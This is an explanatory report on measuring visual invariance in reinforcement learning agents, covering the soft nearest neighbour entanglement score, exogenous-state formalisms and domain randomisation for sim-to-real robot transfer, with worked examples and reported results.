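# Measuring visual invariance of reinforcement learning agents: representational entanglement and domain randomisation

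## Visual variation, layers and invariance in trained agents

A reinforcement learning agent, a program that learns by trial and error, is visually invariant if its internal processing or its behaviour stays the same when its camera image changes in ways irrelevant to its task. A robot that learned to lift a cup from a white table is invariant to table colour if it makes the same movements at a brown one. Visual invariance matters most in robotics, where engineers often train agents in a simulator whose images differ from those of a real camera. Researchers study it by comparing the activity inside a trained neural network under different visual conditions, and by measuring how often the agent still succeeds when the visuals change.

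### Learning to act from images

Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes an agent and an environment that take turns. The environment sends an observation, which the agent uses to update its internal state. The agent then chooses an action using its policy, a rule that maps internal states to actions. A reward function assigns a number to each action in each situation. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards, and the value function gives that expected sum for any starting state.

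*Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* (Dai, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2019) applied this scheme to two simulated robot arms, Fetch and Jaco, that must reach a red ball. The observation is a single colour image of 64 by 64 pixels. For the Fetch arm, the ball lies on a table, and each action shifts the gripper by up to 5 cm along three axes. For the Jaco arm, the ball hangs within a cube 40 cm wide, and each action sets the speeds of six joints. The reward is 1 when the arm comes within 10 cm of the ball's centre and 0 otherwise. A discount of 0.99 per step favours reaching the ball quickly, since a reward earned at the tenth step counts for about 0.91 and one earned at the fiftieth for about 0.61. Some agents also receive proprioception, the robot's direct readings of its own joints, while the others must find both the ball and their own arm in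 the image.

The image first passes through two convolutional layers. Each slides a set of small filters across the image, and each filter responds wherever it meets its pattern, such as an edge or a patch of red. Each unit in a fully connected layer then takes a weighted sum of all these responses, which lets the layer combine evidence from distant parts of the image. Agents with proprioception receive it at this point. Next, a recurrent layer called a long short-term memory (LSTM) layer carries information from one time step to the next, which helps when the gripper hides the ball from the camera. The last layer outputs the policy's probabilities for each action and an estimate of the value function. A layer's representation of an image is the vector of activations it produces for that image.

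Dai and colleagues trained the whole stack with proximal policy optimisation, a standard algorithm that makes an action more probable when its result was better than the value estimate, and limits how far the policy can move in one update. The reward includes no term for the table or the floor, so the way the layers process those pixels is a by-product of maximising reward. A traditional robot would have a separate perception module that output the ball's coordinates and discarded the rest of the picture. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, describe how end-to-end models blur the boundaries between perceiving, planning and acting. In such a network, no designer has fixed the point at which information about the table's colour should be discarded, and the network may never discard it.

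### Nuisance and content in one picture

Suppose the table in front of the Fetch arm turns from grey to green while the ball and arm stay still. The correct movement stays the same, so table colour is a nuisance factor, as are the floor texture and the backdrop. The ball's position is task-relevant content, because moving the ball 10 cm to the left changes the correct movement, even though it may change far fewer pixels. The amount of change in the image is therefore a poor guide to which changes matter.

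The same visual property can be a nuisance on one object and content on another. Colour is a nuisance on the table but content on the ball, because the agent can recognise its target by its redness. When Dai and colleagues varied the visuals during training, they changed the colours and textures of the robot, table, floor and backdrop, but not the ball. The robot arm has both kinds of property. Its colour is irrelevant, but an agent without proprioception has to read its pose from the image.

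### The formal split

*Provable RL with Exogenous Distractors via Multistep Inverse Dynamics* (Efroni, Misra and colleagues, 2021) formalises this distinction as the exogenous block Markov decision process. In its example, an agent walks along a path beside a pond. The agent controls its position on the path, but not the ducks, ripples and changing sunlight that fill its camera image and follow their own patterns.

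The hidden state of the world is a pair z = (s, ξ). The first part, s, is the endogenous state: the positions of ball and arm in the reaching task. The second, ξ, is the exogenous state: table colour, floor texture, lighting. An action a moves the world to its next state according to

T(s′, ξ′ | s, ξ, a) = T(s′ | s, a) · T_ξ(ξ′ | ξ).

The agent's actions affect only s, and neither s nor ξ influences how the other develops. In *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning*, Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025) write the reward as R(s, a), which makes explicit that ξ does not affect it. The image x depends on both s and ξ, which can affect the same pixels. For example, dimmer light changes the pixels that show the ball.

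One further condition, the block assumption, requires that no image can arise from two different hidden states. It guarantees that a perfect encoder exists, a function φ* that takes an image and returns exactly s. An encoder φ learned by a network, meaning its layers up to some chosen depth, is invariant if

φ(x) = φ(x′) whenever x and x′ share the same s.

This condition alone is too weak, because a network that output the same vector for every image would satisfy it but could never find the ball. Luo and colleagues therefore define perfect denoising with three images. Two of them, x and x₊, share the same s, and the third, x₋, has a different s. The encoder must give φ(x) = φ(x₊) ≠ φ(x₋). It must distinguish different task states even when they require the same next movement, because the value estimate uses the same layers and a state with the ball 5 cm away has a higher value than one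 with the ball 30 cm away.

Efroni and colleagues name two ways an encoder can fail. Over-abstraction merges states that differ in s, while under-abstraction splits one s into needless copies, one for each arrangement of the ducks. With the arm held still, 80 ball positions and 1,000 table colours make 80,000 hidden states, and an under-abstracting agent may have to learn separately in each of them what it could have learned in 80.

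The reaching task does not fully fit this model, because the block assumption fails when the gripper hides the ball. A single image is then compatible with several ball positions, so no encoder of single images can recover s, and the agent needs the memory in its LSTM layer. The definition of invariance still works if x stands for the recent history of images.

### The moved camera

A change of viewpoint is harder to classify than a change of colour. Luo and colleagues list viewpoint, along with background and lighting, as a task-irrelevant variation. This fits the formal split for the reaching arm, because moving the camera moves neither the ball nor the arm, so the correct motor command stays the same. But after the camera shifts sideways, the centre of the image corresponds to a different spot on the table. A network can discard table colour in its first layer and lose nothing, but it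 must account for the camera's position to locate the ball relative to the arm, and only then can it produce an output that doesn't depend on that position.

Dai and colleagues moved the camera by 20 cm after training, a change none of their agents had seen before. The Fetch agents' success rates fell from at least 98% to about 15% or less, and the Jaco agents succeeded in between 14% and 40% of trials. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar drop in a much larger model, which follows written instructions and learned from demonstrations instead of rewards. After tuning with a fixed camera, the model succeeded in 91.1% of trials from that viewpoint and in 16.8% when the camera moved.

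*From Fixed to Free Cameras* (2026) traces the problem to a mismatch of coordinates. The image is in the camera's frame of reference and the action is in the frame of the robot's base, so the network must learn a conversion between them that holds only for the camera mountings it has seen. The paper proposes expressing actions in the camera's frame, where a leftward shift in the image always corresponds to the same direction of movement. The numbers that make up the correct action then change when the camera turns, so whether viewpoint counts as a nuisance depends on which frame the designer uses for the actions. *Selective Cross-View Consistency for World Action Models* (2026) explicitly assumes that the action is the same across viewpoints, provided that the designer expresses it in the base frame and both views show what the task requires.

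Jiang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Do You Know Where Your Camera Is?*, trained policies by imitation with cameras in many positions and found that the policies often inferred the camera's position from the fixed table and floor. When the team randomised where the robot stood on the table and how the table stood on the floor, this cue became useless, and their baseline policy did worse on all six tasks. So the floor, a pure nuisance under a fixed camera, can carry useful information when the camera's position varies, and an encoder that erased it would lose that information. Changes in colour, texture and lighting are therefore a cleaner test of invariance.

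### From simulator to world

Robot learning relies heavily on simulation because training by trial and error takes many attempts. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) defines the reality gap as the difference between the simulated and real environments, and divides it into two main parts. The dynamics gap concerns how objects move. The perception gap concerns sensor readings, such as how far the distribution of simulated images lies from that of real images for the same physical state. Simple renderers leave out lens flare, colour fringing and rolling-shutter distortions, and generic materials lack the fine texture of real surfaces. In *DeGuV*, Pham, Chi and colleagues (2025) trained manipulation policies in simulation and ran them on a real Franka Emika arm. They name object texture, colour and lighting as the variations that degrade real-world performance.

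Aljalbout and colleagues distinguish the reality gap from the performance gap, which is the difference between a given policy's results in simulation and in the real world. The performance gap can be small even when the reality gap is large, if the policy is insensitive to the differences between simulator and reality. This is the goal of visual invariance. In the notation above, the move from simulator to reality is partly a change in ξ, and an agent that responds only to s would not be affected by that part.

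Visual domain randomisation trains the agent in a simulator whose colours, textures or lighting change at random while the task stays the same. Designers hope the agent will learn to act well across all these variations, and that real images will then look to it like one more variation.

In *Robust Visual Domain Randomization for Reinforcement Learning*, Slaoui, Clements and colleagues (2019) contrast visual randomisation with randomising the dynamics, such as an object's mass. An agent should adjust its behaviour to an object's mass but has no reason to adjust it to a table's colour.

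### Invariant layers and invariant behaviour

The definition above applies to an encoder inside the network, but a second definition applies to what the agent does. *Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models* (2022) calls a policy endogenous if it does not depend on the exogenous noise. For the reaching arm, this means that the action probabilities are the same whenever the ball and arm are in the same positions, whatever the table looks like.

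An agent's actions can be invariant to a visual change even when its representation is not. Suppose a layer has two units, one holding the ball's direction u and the other the table's colour d, and the output layer computes 1·u + 0·d. Changing the table's colour changes the representation but not the action, because the output layer gives the domain information no weight. A measurement on the two-unit layer would therefore show no invariance, even though the agent's behaviour is perfectly invariant.

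Conversely, if a layer's activations are exactly equal for two images, and later layers receive input only through that layer, the actions must also be equal. But trained networks achieve only approximate equality, and a later layer can magnify the remaining difference. If d varies by 0.01 and the output layer gives it a weight of 100, the action shifts by a full unit. Huang and colleagues point to both possibilities when they write that "feature invariance and policy invariance are not equivalent", so they enforce agreement at the model's action output.

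Slaoui and colleagues trained an agent to balance a pole on a cart against randomly coloured backgrounds, but its internal representation was clearly not invariant to colour. When they showed it the same situations against pink and green backgrounds, a two-dimensional plot of its last hidden layer separated into groups by colour. They inferred that the agent had probably learned a different policy for each background, and its scores did vary with colour. The plot alone could not show that the policies differed, because the output layer might have ignored the separation.

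Success rates can also be a misleading measure of invariance, since two different policies may both succeed. In a small grid world with two equally good routes to the goal, Slaoui and colleagues gave the agent its position and an extra number ξ, either +5 or −5, that had no effect on the task. Agents trained on both values solved the problem, but they took the same route under both only 86% of the time.

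There are three main views on how to obtain invariance. The first is that randomising the simulator's visuals is enough. The second is that training should directly penalise differences between representations or outputs. The third is that the network should separate visual factors into different dimensions, or take its features from an encoder pretrained on large image collections. Supporters of these views disagree about whether a high entanglement score, which measures how thoroughly a layer mixes images from different visual conditions, shows that a randomised agent ignores appearance, as Dai and colleagues concluded. They also disagree about whether invariance measured inside a network predicts robust behaviour, and about which strategy gives the most robustness for the resources it uses.

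## How the entanglement score is computed and read

An entanglement score measures the kind of grouping by colour that Slaoui and colleagues saw in their plot of an agent's hidden layer. It takes a batch of images, the activations that one layer produces for each image, and a label for each image, such as its background colour. The score is low if images with the same label lie close together in the layer, and high if images with different labels mix. It is called the soft nearest neighbour loss, with "loss" in the name because researchers first used it as a quantity to minimise in training.

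### A neighbour drawn at random

Take one image i from a batch of b images and draw one of the others at random as its neighbour, in a way that favours close images. If x_i is the layer's activation vector for image i, the probability of drawing image j is

p_ij = exp(−‖x_i − x_j‖² / T) / Σ_{k≠i} exp(−‖x_i − x_k‖² / T).

Here ‖x_i − x_j‖² is the squared distance between the two vectors, and T is the temperature, a positive number that controls how much probability goes to distant images. The sum in the denominator runs over the other b − 1 images, so the probabilities add up to 1.

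Now add up p_ij over all the images j that have the same label as i. The result, P_i, is the probability that the neighbour shares i's label. The score is the average of its negative logarithm over the batch:

score = −(1/b) Σ_i ln P_i.

An image contributes 0 to the score if its neighbour is certain to share its label, 0.69 if the probability of sharing it is one half, and 4.6 if that probability is 1%. Every label needs at least two images in the batch, since an image with no possible match would have P_i = 0 and make the score infinite.

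At T = 1, a point at distance 1 is about twenty times as likely to be the neighbour as a point at distance 2. At T = 100, the two are almost equally likely. The score therefore depends only on whether the very closest images share a label when the temperature is low, and on the whole batch when it is high.

### From classifier to measuring instrument

The random draw comes from work on classification. A k-nearest-neighbour classifier labels a new point by a vote among the k closest training points, so its accuracy depends on how it measures distance. In *Neighbourhood Components Analysis* (2004), Goldberger, Roweis and colleagues learned a distance measure by applying a linear transformation to labelled points. The number of errors is hard to minimise directly, because it can jump when a tiny change in the transformation gives a point a new nearest neighbour. They therefore let each point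 draw a neighbour at random and take its label. The expected number of correct labels changes smoothly with the transformation, so an algorithm can improve it in small steps.

Goldberger and colleagues also tried maximising the sum of ln P_i, which is equivalent to maximising the probability that every point gets the right label at once, and the results were very similar. The entanglement score is the negative of this sum divided by the number of points. The 2004 formula had no T, but changing the scale of the transformation had the same effect, since doubling every distance is equivalent to dividing T by four. They interpreted the learned scale as an estimate of how many neighbours to consult.

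Salakhutdinov and Hinton (2007), in *Learning a Nonlinear Embedding by Preserving Class Neighbourhood Structure*, replaced the linear transformation with a multilayer network that compressed a picture of a handwritten digit into 30 numbers. A nearest-neighbour vote on those numbers misread between 1.00% and 1.08% of the test digits, compared with 1.4% for a support vector machine, a standard classifier. In their experiments the sum of probabilities worked slightly better than the sum of logarithms. They suspected that outliers caused the difference, because the logarithm heavily penalises any point with no member of its own class nearby. The entanglement score also uses the logarithm, so it is just as sensitive to outliers. In a batch of 100 images, one image with P_i = e⁻⁵⁰ adds 0.5 to the score.

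Frosst, Papernot and Hinton (2019), in *Analyzing and Improving Representations with the Soft Nearest Neighbor Loss*, used the loss to measure entanglement inside a network that trains on another objective. They introduced a temperature, T, and noted that its value can change the result considerably, so they defined the score as the lowest loss over all temperatures. (Their printed formula has "argmin", which would return the best temperature, but their definition in words is the minimum loss.) They searched for this minimum by gradient descent from a preset T, and found the search more stable when they adjusted 1/T instead. Any temperature gives a loss at or above the minimum, so a search that stops early overstates the entanglement.

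The later paper *σ²R Loss* (La Grassa, Gallo and Landro, 2020) treats T as a fixed setting instead of minimising the score over it, and a score at a fixed T can behave very differently from the minimised score.

### Four points on a line

As an example, four points lie on a line at 0, 1, 3 and 4, with labels A, A, B and B, and T = 1. For the point at 0, the weights are e⁻¹ = 0.368 for the point at 1, e⁻⁹ = 0.0001 for the point at 3, and almost nothing for the point at 4. The probability of drawing the other A is therefore 0.9997, which adds −ln 0.9997 = 0.0003 to the sum. The point at 1 is closer to the Bs. Its weights are 0.368 for the other A and 0.018 for the B at 3, so the probability of a match is 0.952, which adds 0.049. By symmetry, the two Bs add the same amounts as the two As, and the average over the four points is about 0.025.

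If the points stay in place but are relabelled A, B, A, B, the point at 0 has its only match at 3. The probability of drawing that match is about 0.0003, so the point contributes 8.00. The point at 1 has its match at 4 and contributes 8.05. The average is about 8.02.

Minimising over T changes both scores. With the labels A, A, B, B, every point's closest neighbour has the same label, so the score falls to 0 as T approaches 0. With A, B, A, B, every closest neighbour has the other label. Raising T then lowers the score, because the distant point with the same label gets nearly as much weight as the other two. As T approaches infinity, the probability of drawing that point approaches 1/3, and the score approaches ln 3 ≈ 1.10.

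The minimisation also removes the effect of scale. Suppose a layer produces the same pattern with activations a tenth of the size, so that the points lie at 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4. With T fixed at 1, these points all count as close to each other, so the loss hardly distinguishes the two labellings.

| Labels in order | T = 1 | T = 1, positions divided by ten | Minimum over T |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, A, B, B | 0.025 | 1.04 | 0 |
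| A, B, A, B | 8.02 | 1.12 | 1.10 |

The last column is the same at both scales because the temperature T can shrink along with the squared distances. This matters when comparing layers or agents, because their activations may differ in size for reasons unrelated to how the images are arranged. If T is fixed, a layer with small activations can seem thoroughly mixed even when its labels are perfectly separate.

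### The ceiling

The value ln 3 is the ceiling for this batch. As T grows, every exponential approaches 1, so every other point becomes equally likely to be the neighbour. If each label has n points, an image has n − 1 possible matches among b − 1 others. Its probability of a match approaches (n − 1)/(b − 1), and the score approaches

ln((b − 1)/(n − 1)).

The minimum over all temperatures cannot exceed this limit. For K labels with equal numbers of images in a large batch, the limit is close to ln K. With two labels and 100 images each, it is ln(199/99) = 0.698, compared with ln 2 = 0.693. The approximation is poor in the four-point example because removing a point from its own group leaves only one match among three candidates. If the labels have unequal numbers of images, the limit is the average of the same expression over the images, each with its own n.

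A raw score is therefore hard to interpret without the number of labels. A score of 0.69 means complete mixing for two labels, but for eight labels it is only a third of the maximum, ln 8 = 2.08. At a fixed temperature the score has no maximum, and the 8.02 above is more than seven times the maximum that would otherwise apply to its batch.

A score can be near 0 even when the points with one label form several separate clusters. Frosst and colleagues gave each class two separate groups of points and moved the points to minimise the loss. The groups stayed separate, because a low loss only requires each point to have close neighbours with the same label. If a layer of a robot's network held separate clusters of green-table and grey-table images for each position of the ball, the score with table colour as the label would still be close to 0.

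### Content labels in image classifiers

Frosst and colleagues labelled each image with the class of object it shows. For a classifier, the class is the content, since it is what the network has to predict. They tracked the score while training a ResNet, a deep network with shortcut connections between layers, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes.

In the last block of layers, entanglement fell sharply at the start of training. It then rose again in every layer except the block's output layer, where it kept falling because that layer has to separate the classes so that a linear function can tell them apart. The rise in the lower layers was less expected. The conclusion was that these layers were discovering features that several classes share, much as a wheel detector would respond to both cars and trucks. The pattern does not hold in a small network trained on MNIST,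 a dataset of handwritten digits. There, the score fell throughout training, probably because digits are easy to separate even as raw pixels.

To test whether mixing in the hidden layers is useful, they trained networks to classify while also raising the entanglement of every hidden layer, and compared them with networks trained only to classify. The table shows the percentage of test images each version classified correctly.

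| Image collection | Best run, with bonus | Best run, without | Average, with bonus | Average, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 99.23 | 98.83 | 99.16 | 98.82 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 91.48 | 90.42 | 91.06 | 90.25 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 88.81 | 87.63 | 89.90 | 89.71 |
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 91.22 | 90.78 | 89.90 | 89.71 |

The SVHN averages are higher than the best SVHN runs and repeat the CIFAR-10 averages, so they are apparently a misprint. The other results all improve slightly with the bonus, by between 0.19 percentage points for the CIFAR-10 average and 1.18 for the best SVHN run. The CIFAR-10 averages cover 100 runs and the other averages cover four. An automated search that could reward or penalise entanglement to varying degrees also settled on a strong reward. On SVHN, the networks with the bonus began to overfit about 5,000 training steps later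 than those without it. All the networks were deliberately simple and used no other techniques against overfitting, so the results don't show how much the bonus would improve a well-tuned system.

These experiments show that a high score with content labels does not mean that a layer has lost the content. The networks with the bonus had more mixing in their hidden layers, yet they classified slightly better. The class could still be recovered from those layers, but it no longer determined which images lay close together.

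Frosst and colleagues also measured a network trained to withstand adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to cause errors. With digit classes as labels, its first convolutional layer scored 2.21, compared with 1.39 for an ordinary network, and its second scored 1.97, compared with 0.75. Its fully connected layer scored lower than the ordinary network's, at 0.46 compared with 1.75. They took the convolutional scores as further evidence that entanglement helps robustness. But they measured all the scores at a fixed T of 100, so some of the difference could come from the size of the activations.

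### When mixing is the aim

A low score in the final layers is a good sign when the labels describe content, but a bad sign when they describe something the network should ignore.

Frosst and colleagues had already used the score this way for generative adversarial networks, which train a generator to produce synthetic images that a second network cannot tell from real ones. They used equal numbers of images labelled "real" and "synthetic", and success meant that the two were thoroughly mixed. The score rose as the generators improved. They also trained a generator directly to maximise the score on raw pixels. This produced realistic digits but failed on the CIFAR-10 photographs, most likely because pixel distance is a poor measure of whether two photographs show similar things. The same limitation applies to robot images, which is a reason to compare them by a layer's activations.

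Dai and colleagues applied the reversed reading to reinforcement learning. An agent has no classes, so they labelled each image with its visual test condition, such as normal visuals, dimmer light or a reflective table. They reasoned that if a layer mixes images from different conditions, the network is largely invariant to whatever distinguishes those conditions. They found higher scores in agents trained with randomised visuals.

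Two details of their method limit what we can conclude from the scores. First, they computed the scores from two-dimensional maps of the activations rather than from the activations themselves. They made these maps with t-SNE, which tries to preserve which points are near each other. Second, they give the temperature as T = 0, where the formula would divide by zero. As T approaches 0, the loss grows without limit if even one image's nearest neighbour has a different label, and it falls to 0 if none does. Their scores are finite and above 0, so they must have used some other temperature, possibly one found by minimising the loss over T.

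### The collapse problem

A high score with nuisance labels may mean that the layer has discarded the nuisance and kept the content, or that it has discarded both. A dead layer, for example, outputs the same vector for every image, so all distances are 0 and every other image is equally likely to be the neighbour. Its score is then exactly at the ceiling at any temperature, and the layer counts as fully invariant by this measure alone, even though it is useless.

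A second set of labels can distinguish the two cases. Suppose the four points on the line are images from the reaching task. The images at 0 and 1 show the ball on the left of a grey and a green table, respectively, and those at 3 and 4 show it on the right of a grey and a green table. Labelling the images by ball position gives the order A, A, B, B and a score of 0, while labelling them by table colour gives A, B, A, B and a score at the ceiling. This layer therefore groups images by task rather than appearance. In a dead layer, both labellings would score ln 3.

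| | Low score with content labels | High score with content labels |
|---|---|---|
| **High score with nuisance labels** | Images group by task state, whatever the visual condition. This is the goal. | Images group by neither. The layer may have collapsed. |
| **Low score with nuisance labels** | Each combination of task state and visual condition has its own group. | Images group by visual condition and not by task state. |

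The top right and bottom left cells correspond to what Efroni and colleagues call over-abstraction and under-abstraction. Detecting under-abstraction requires a suitable batch. In the four-image example, no two images share both ball position and table colour, so each image's nearest neighbour must differ from it in at least one of them, and the two scores cannot both be 0. If the batch had two images of each combination, differing slightly in backdrop, for example, each image's nearest neighbour could be the other image of the same combination, and both scores could be 0. A researcher who shows each task state only once under each condition could therefore miss an under-abstracted layer.

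Findings by Frosst and colleagues in classifiers leave the top right cell ambiguous. A layer can score high with content labels either because it has collapsed or because it keeps the content in directions that contribute little to distance. A low content score does rule out collapse. When the score is high, a linear probe, which is a linear classifier trained on the frozen activations, can often distinguish the two cases by testing whether the ball's position is still recoverable.

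An agent's success rate also helps rule out collapsed layers. If an agent reliably reaches balls in random positions, and the image is its only source of information about the ball, then no layer on the path from image to action can have collapsed completely. Partial collapse is still possible. A layer might preserve whether the ball is on the left or the right but lose its exact position, and the agent could still succeed in a task that counts any approach within 10 cm as a success.

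Content labels take some work to define for a robot because positions vary continuously. The simplest approach is to test at fixed positions and give each its own label, but then the two scores have different ceilings. Suppose a batch shows 80 ball positions under eight visual conditions, with one image of each combination. With conditions as labels, each label has 80 images and the ceiling is ln(639/79) = 2.09. With positions as labels, each label has eight images and the ceiling is ln(639/7) = 4.51. A score of 2 therefore means almost complete mixing for condition labels but is less than half the ceiling for position labels, so the two scores are comparable only as fractions of their ceilings.

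Goldberger and colleagues suggested another approach, which counts two images as a match to the degree that their continuous labels agree. They tested it on pairs of pictures showing different people's faces at nearly the same tilt and size. A network with only two output numbers, trained to place the members of each pair close together, learned to represent tilt and size. In this report's terms, tilt and size were the content and identity was a nuisance factor. For a reaching robot, the same method could treat two images as a partial match when the ball's position differs by 2 cm between them, and as no match when it differs by 20 cm.

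Even the best cell of the table does not establish strict invariance. In the four-image example, a green table always shifts the point by 1. This shift is too small to change which ball position an image groups with, so the score does not reflect it, but a later layer could amplify it.

### Other senses of "entangled"

A high entanglement score is not the opposite of a disentangled representation, although the terms are easy to confuse. A representation is disentangled if separate dimensions carry separate factors of variation, which the literature usually presents as desirable. A layer with two units can illustrate the difference.

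In a representation with two units, one could hold the ball's position (0 for left, 3 for right) and the other the table's colour (0 for grey, 1 for green). This representation is perfectly disentangled. Images that share only a ball position are 1 apart and images that share only a colour are 3 apart, so the score is 0 with content labels and at the ceiling with nuisance labels. If green were 10 instead of 1, the representation would still be disentangled and carry the same information, but colour would dominate the distances and the two scores would swap. The agent's actions need not change, because the next layer could compensate by giving the colour unit a tenth of its former weight.

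A representation can also lose its disentanglement while both scores stay the same. Disentanglement depends on which units carry which factor, and rotating the two axes by 45 degrees gives each unit a blend of position and colour. The entanglement score depends only on the distances between images, which the rotation does not change.

The two ideas can also work together. Salakhutdinov and Hinton trained a network to compress images of digits into 50 numbers, but applied the neighbour objective to only 30 of them. The other 20 could hold whatever else the network needed to redraw the image, such as slant or stroke thickness. Varying one of the 30 turned the redrawn digit into a different digit, while varying one of the 20 did not. The separation was incomplete, however. A nearest-neighbour vote using only the 20 misread 4.3% of the digits, compared with about 1% using the 30. Salakhutdinov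 and Hinton took this as a sign that the class information was concentrated in the 30. But random guessing would misread 90%, so the 20 still held most of what a classifier needed to identify the digit.

The word "entangled" has an unrelated meaning in "entangled bisimulation", a method from the same field with a similar aim. *Efficient Embedding of Semantic Similarity in Control Policies via Entangled Bisimulation* (Bertran, Talbott and colleagues, 2022) uses it to train agents to ignore visual distractions. A bisimulation metric is a distance between states that is small when the states lead to similar behaviour or rewards, however different they look. Estimating it means comparing random samples, because both the policy and the environment can be random.

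Sampling actions independently can give a state a nonzero distance from itself. Suppose a policy chooses −1 or +1 by coin toss. If one compares a state with itself, using a separate toss for each copy, the actions differ half the time and the average difference is 1. Bertran and colleagues use the same random numbers for both copies, so the actions always agree and the distance is 0. "Entangled" refers to these shared random numbers, not to how a layer mixes images with different labels.

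## The case for randomising the visuals in simulation

Domain randomisation changes only the simulator, not the network or the training objective. Its supporters argue that an agent can succeed across all the random colours and textures only by ignoring them, and that it will then ignore the appearance of a real table too. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) write in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks* that, with enough variability, "the real world may appear to the model as just another variation". If they are right, engineers can use a fast, crude renderer, because variety in the images matters more than realism.

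### Why variation should lead to invariance

Suppose an agent's last layer computes its movement as u + w·d + b, where u is the correct movement, d is a number that encodes the table's colour, w is the weight on colour and b is a constant. If every training image has the same table colour d₀, the agent can set b = −w·d₀. The colour term then cancels and the movement is correct for any w, so nothing in training pushes w towards zero. On a new table with colour d₁, the movement is wrong by w(d₁ − d₀).

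If the colour varies at random during training, with mean d₀ and variance σ², the best constant is still −w·d₀, but the average squared error becomes w²σ², which is zero only if w = 0. Training therefore penalises any use of colour more heavily as σ² increases.

The penalty applies to the output, so the layer below may still encode d. Randomisation therefore encourages an invariant policy directly, but an invariant representation only indirectly.

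Unlike the linear layer, a deep network can also avoid the penalty by learning separate policies. With two table colours, it could learn one policy for grey tables and another for green ones, as Slaoui and colleagues suspected of their pole-balancing agent. This becomes harder with each added colour, because the network would have to learn the task again for every one. If each image has a new combination of colours and textures, a single policy that ignores them should be much easier to learn. Experiments are needed to check whether training tends to find that policy.

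How much variation is enough? Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues (2025), in *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, use a bound, proved by Gerken and Kessel, that answers this for an idealised case. Let G be the full set of transformations that should leave the action unchanged, and let B be the smaller set that appears in training. Both must be groups in the mathematical sense, so that combining or undoing transformations never leads outside the set. If ψ(g) is the matrix that applies transformation g to an input, the gap between the two sets is

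κ = max_{g∈G} min_{b∈B} ‖ψ(g) − ψ(b)‖.

In words, κ is the distance from the worst-covered transformation to its nearest neighbour in the training set. The bound then states that

|f(x) − f(ψ(g)x)| ≤ κ·C(x),

where f is the average output of an infinite ensemble of infinitely wide networks, and C(x) depends on the input but not on the transformation.

One of their examples is a simulated arm whose shoulder can sit anywhere on a circle around the goal. If training includes four positions, 90 degrees apart, the worst-covered position is 45 degrees from the nearest training position, and κ = 2 sin(22.5°) = 0.77. With eight evenly spaced positions, κ falls to 0.39. Doubling the number of variations roughly halves the possible departure from invariance.

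The bound supports the intuition that coverage matters, but it doesn't apply directly to a real agent. Replacing a table's texture with a random one is not an invertible matrix operation, so the theory doesn't cover textures. A single trained network also lacks the infinite ensemble's guarantee. Weltevrede and colleagues note that a network trained on transformed data may become only approximately invariant, or invariant only on data like its training data.

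### The first robots trained this way

*CAD2RL* (Sadeghi and Levine, 2016) used randomised images to train a quadrotor drone to fly along indoor corridors without hitting anything. The network divides a single colour image into a grid of 41 by 41 cells and estimates how well the drone would avoid collisions if it flew towards each cell. It was trained in nine synthetic hallways with random textures, lighting and furniture. The drone then flew in real buildings, where it had some collisions but did better than the baseline methods.

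Sadeghi and Levine attributed this success to the network's representations. They wrote that the varied rendering "makes the learned representations invariant to surface appearance", so the network learns geometric features instead. Their evidence came from flights and tests of depth prediction, so they inferred the invariance rather than measuring it.

Tobin and colleagues chose a task that needs more precision. They trained an object detector, with labelled images instead of rewards, to output the position of a block on a table. The simulator gave each surface a flat random colour, a gradient between two colours or a chequered pattern. It also varied the lights, moved the camera within a box of 10 by 5 by 10 cm, and added up to ten distractor objects. The block's texture was random too, so the detector could recognise it only by shape and size. In the reaching task, by contrast, the ball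 is always red and its colour matters to the task.

On 480 webcam photographs, the detector located blocks to within about 1.5 cm on average, accurately enough for a robot to grasp them in a cluttered scene. Tobin and colleagues noted that the drone's network had started from weights pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of real photographs. In most cases, their own detector worked about as well from random weights as from pretrained ones, as long as training included enough textures. But its error on simulated images was only 0.3 to 0.5 cm, so real images were not quite equivalent to another variation of the simulation. They described the difference as overfitting to the simulator.

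OpenAI used randomisation to train a five-fingered robot hand to turn objects in its grasp, and later work extended the method to solving a Rubik's Cube, as Xue, Ben and colleagues (2025) recount in *VIRAL*. The Rubik's Cube project also automated the choice of how much to vary each property. Training began in a single environment, and an algorithm widened each property's range once the agent performed well at the range's current limits, so engineers no longer had to guess in advance how much variation the agent could learn to handle.

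### Humanoid robots in 2025 and 2026

Randomisation is now standard in training humanoid robots in simulation. In *Opening the Sim-to-Real Door for Humanoid Pixel-to-Action Policy Transfer*, Xue, He and colleagues (2025) trained a system called DoorMan to walk up to a door, open it and go through. They first used reinforcement learning to train a teacher that had the exact positions of the door and handle. A student network, given only colour camera images and the robot's joint readings, then learned to imitate the teacher, and further reinforcement learning improved the student. In real buildings it had not encountered before, DoorMan succeeded in 83% of trials, compared with 80% for expert human operators and 60% for beginners controlling the same robot with a virtual-reality headset.

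To measure what randomisation contributed, the team trained versions with different amounts of it and tested each in 120 trials on unseen doors. The table shows the percentage of successful trials. "Varied lighting" means that training drew from 5,233 surrounding light maps, which imitate different places and times of day.

| Surfaces in training | Varied lighting | Push, lever handle | Pull, lever handle | Push bar |
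|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default grey | No | 10.8 | 5.0 | 20.0 |
| Random flat colours | Yes | 67.5 | 65.8 | 70.0 |
| 10% of realistic materials | No | 58.3 | 50.8 | 76.7 |
| 10% of realistic materials | Yes | 79.2 | 77.5 | 77.5 |
| All realistic materials | No | 73.3 | 55.8 | 76.7 |
| All realistic materials | Yes | 85.8 | 80.8 | 85.0 |

Random flat colours, which resemble the textures used in 2017, account for most of the improvement. Realistic materials add another 15 to 18 percentage points, so realism helps, although researchers had hoped early on that variety would be enough. Using a tenth of the materials works nearly as well as using all of them. Varied lighting helps most with pulling a door open, the longest and hardest of the three tasks, where it adds 25 percentage points when all materials are used.

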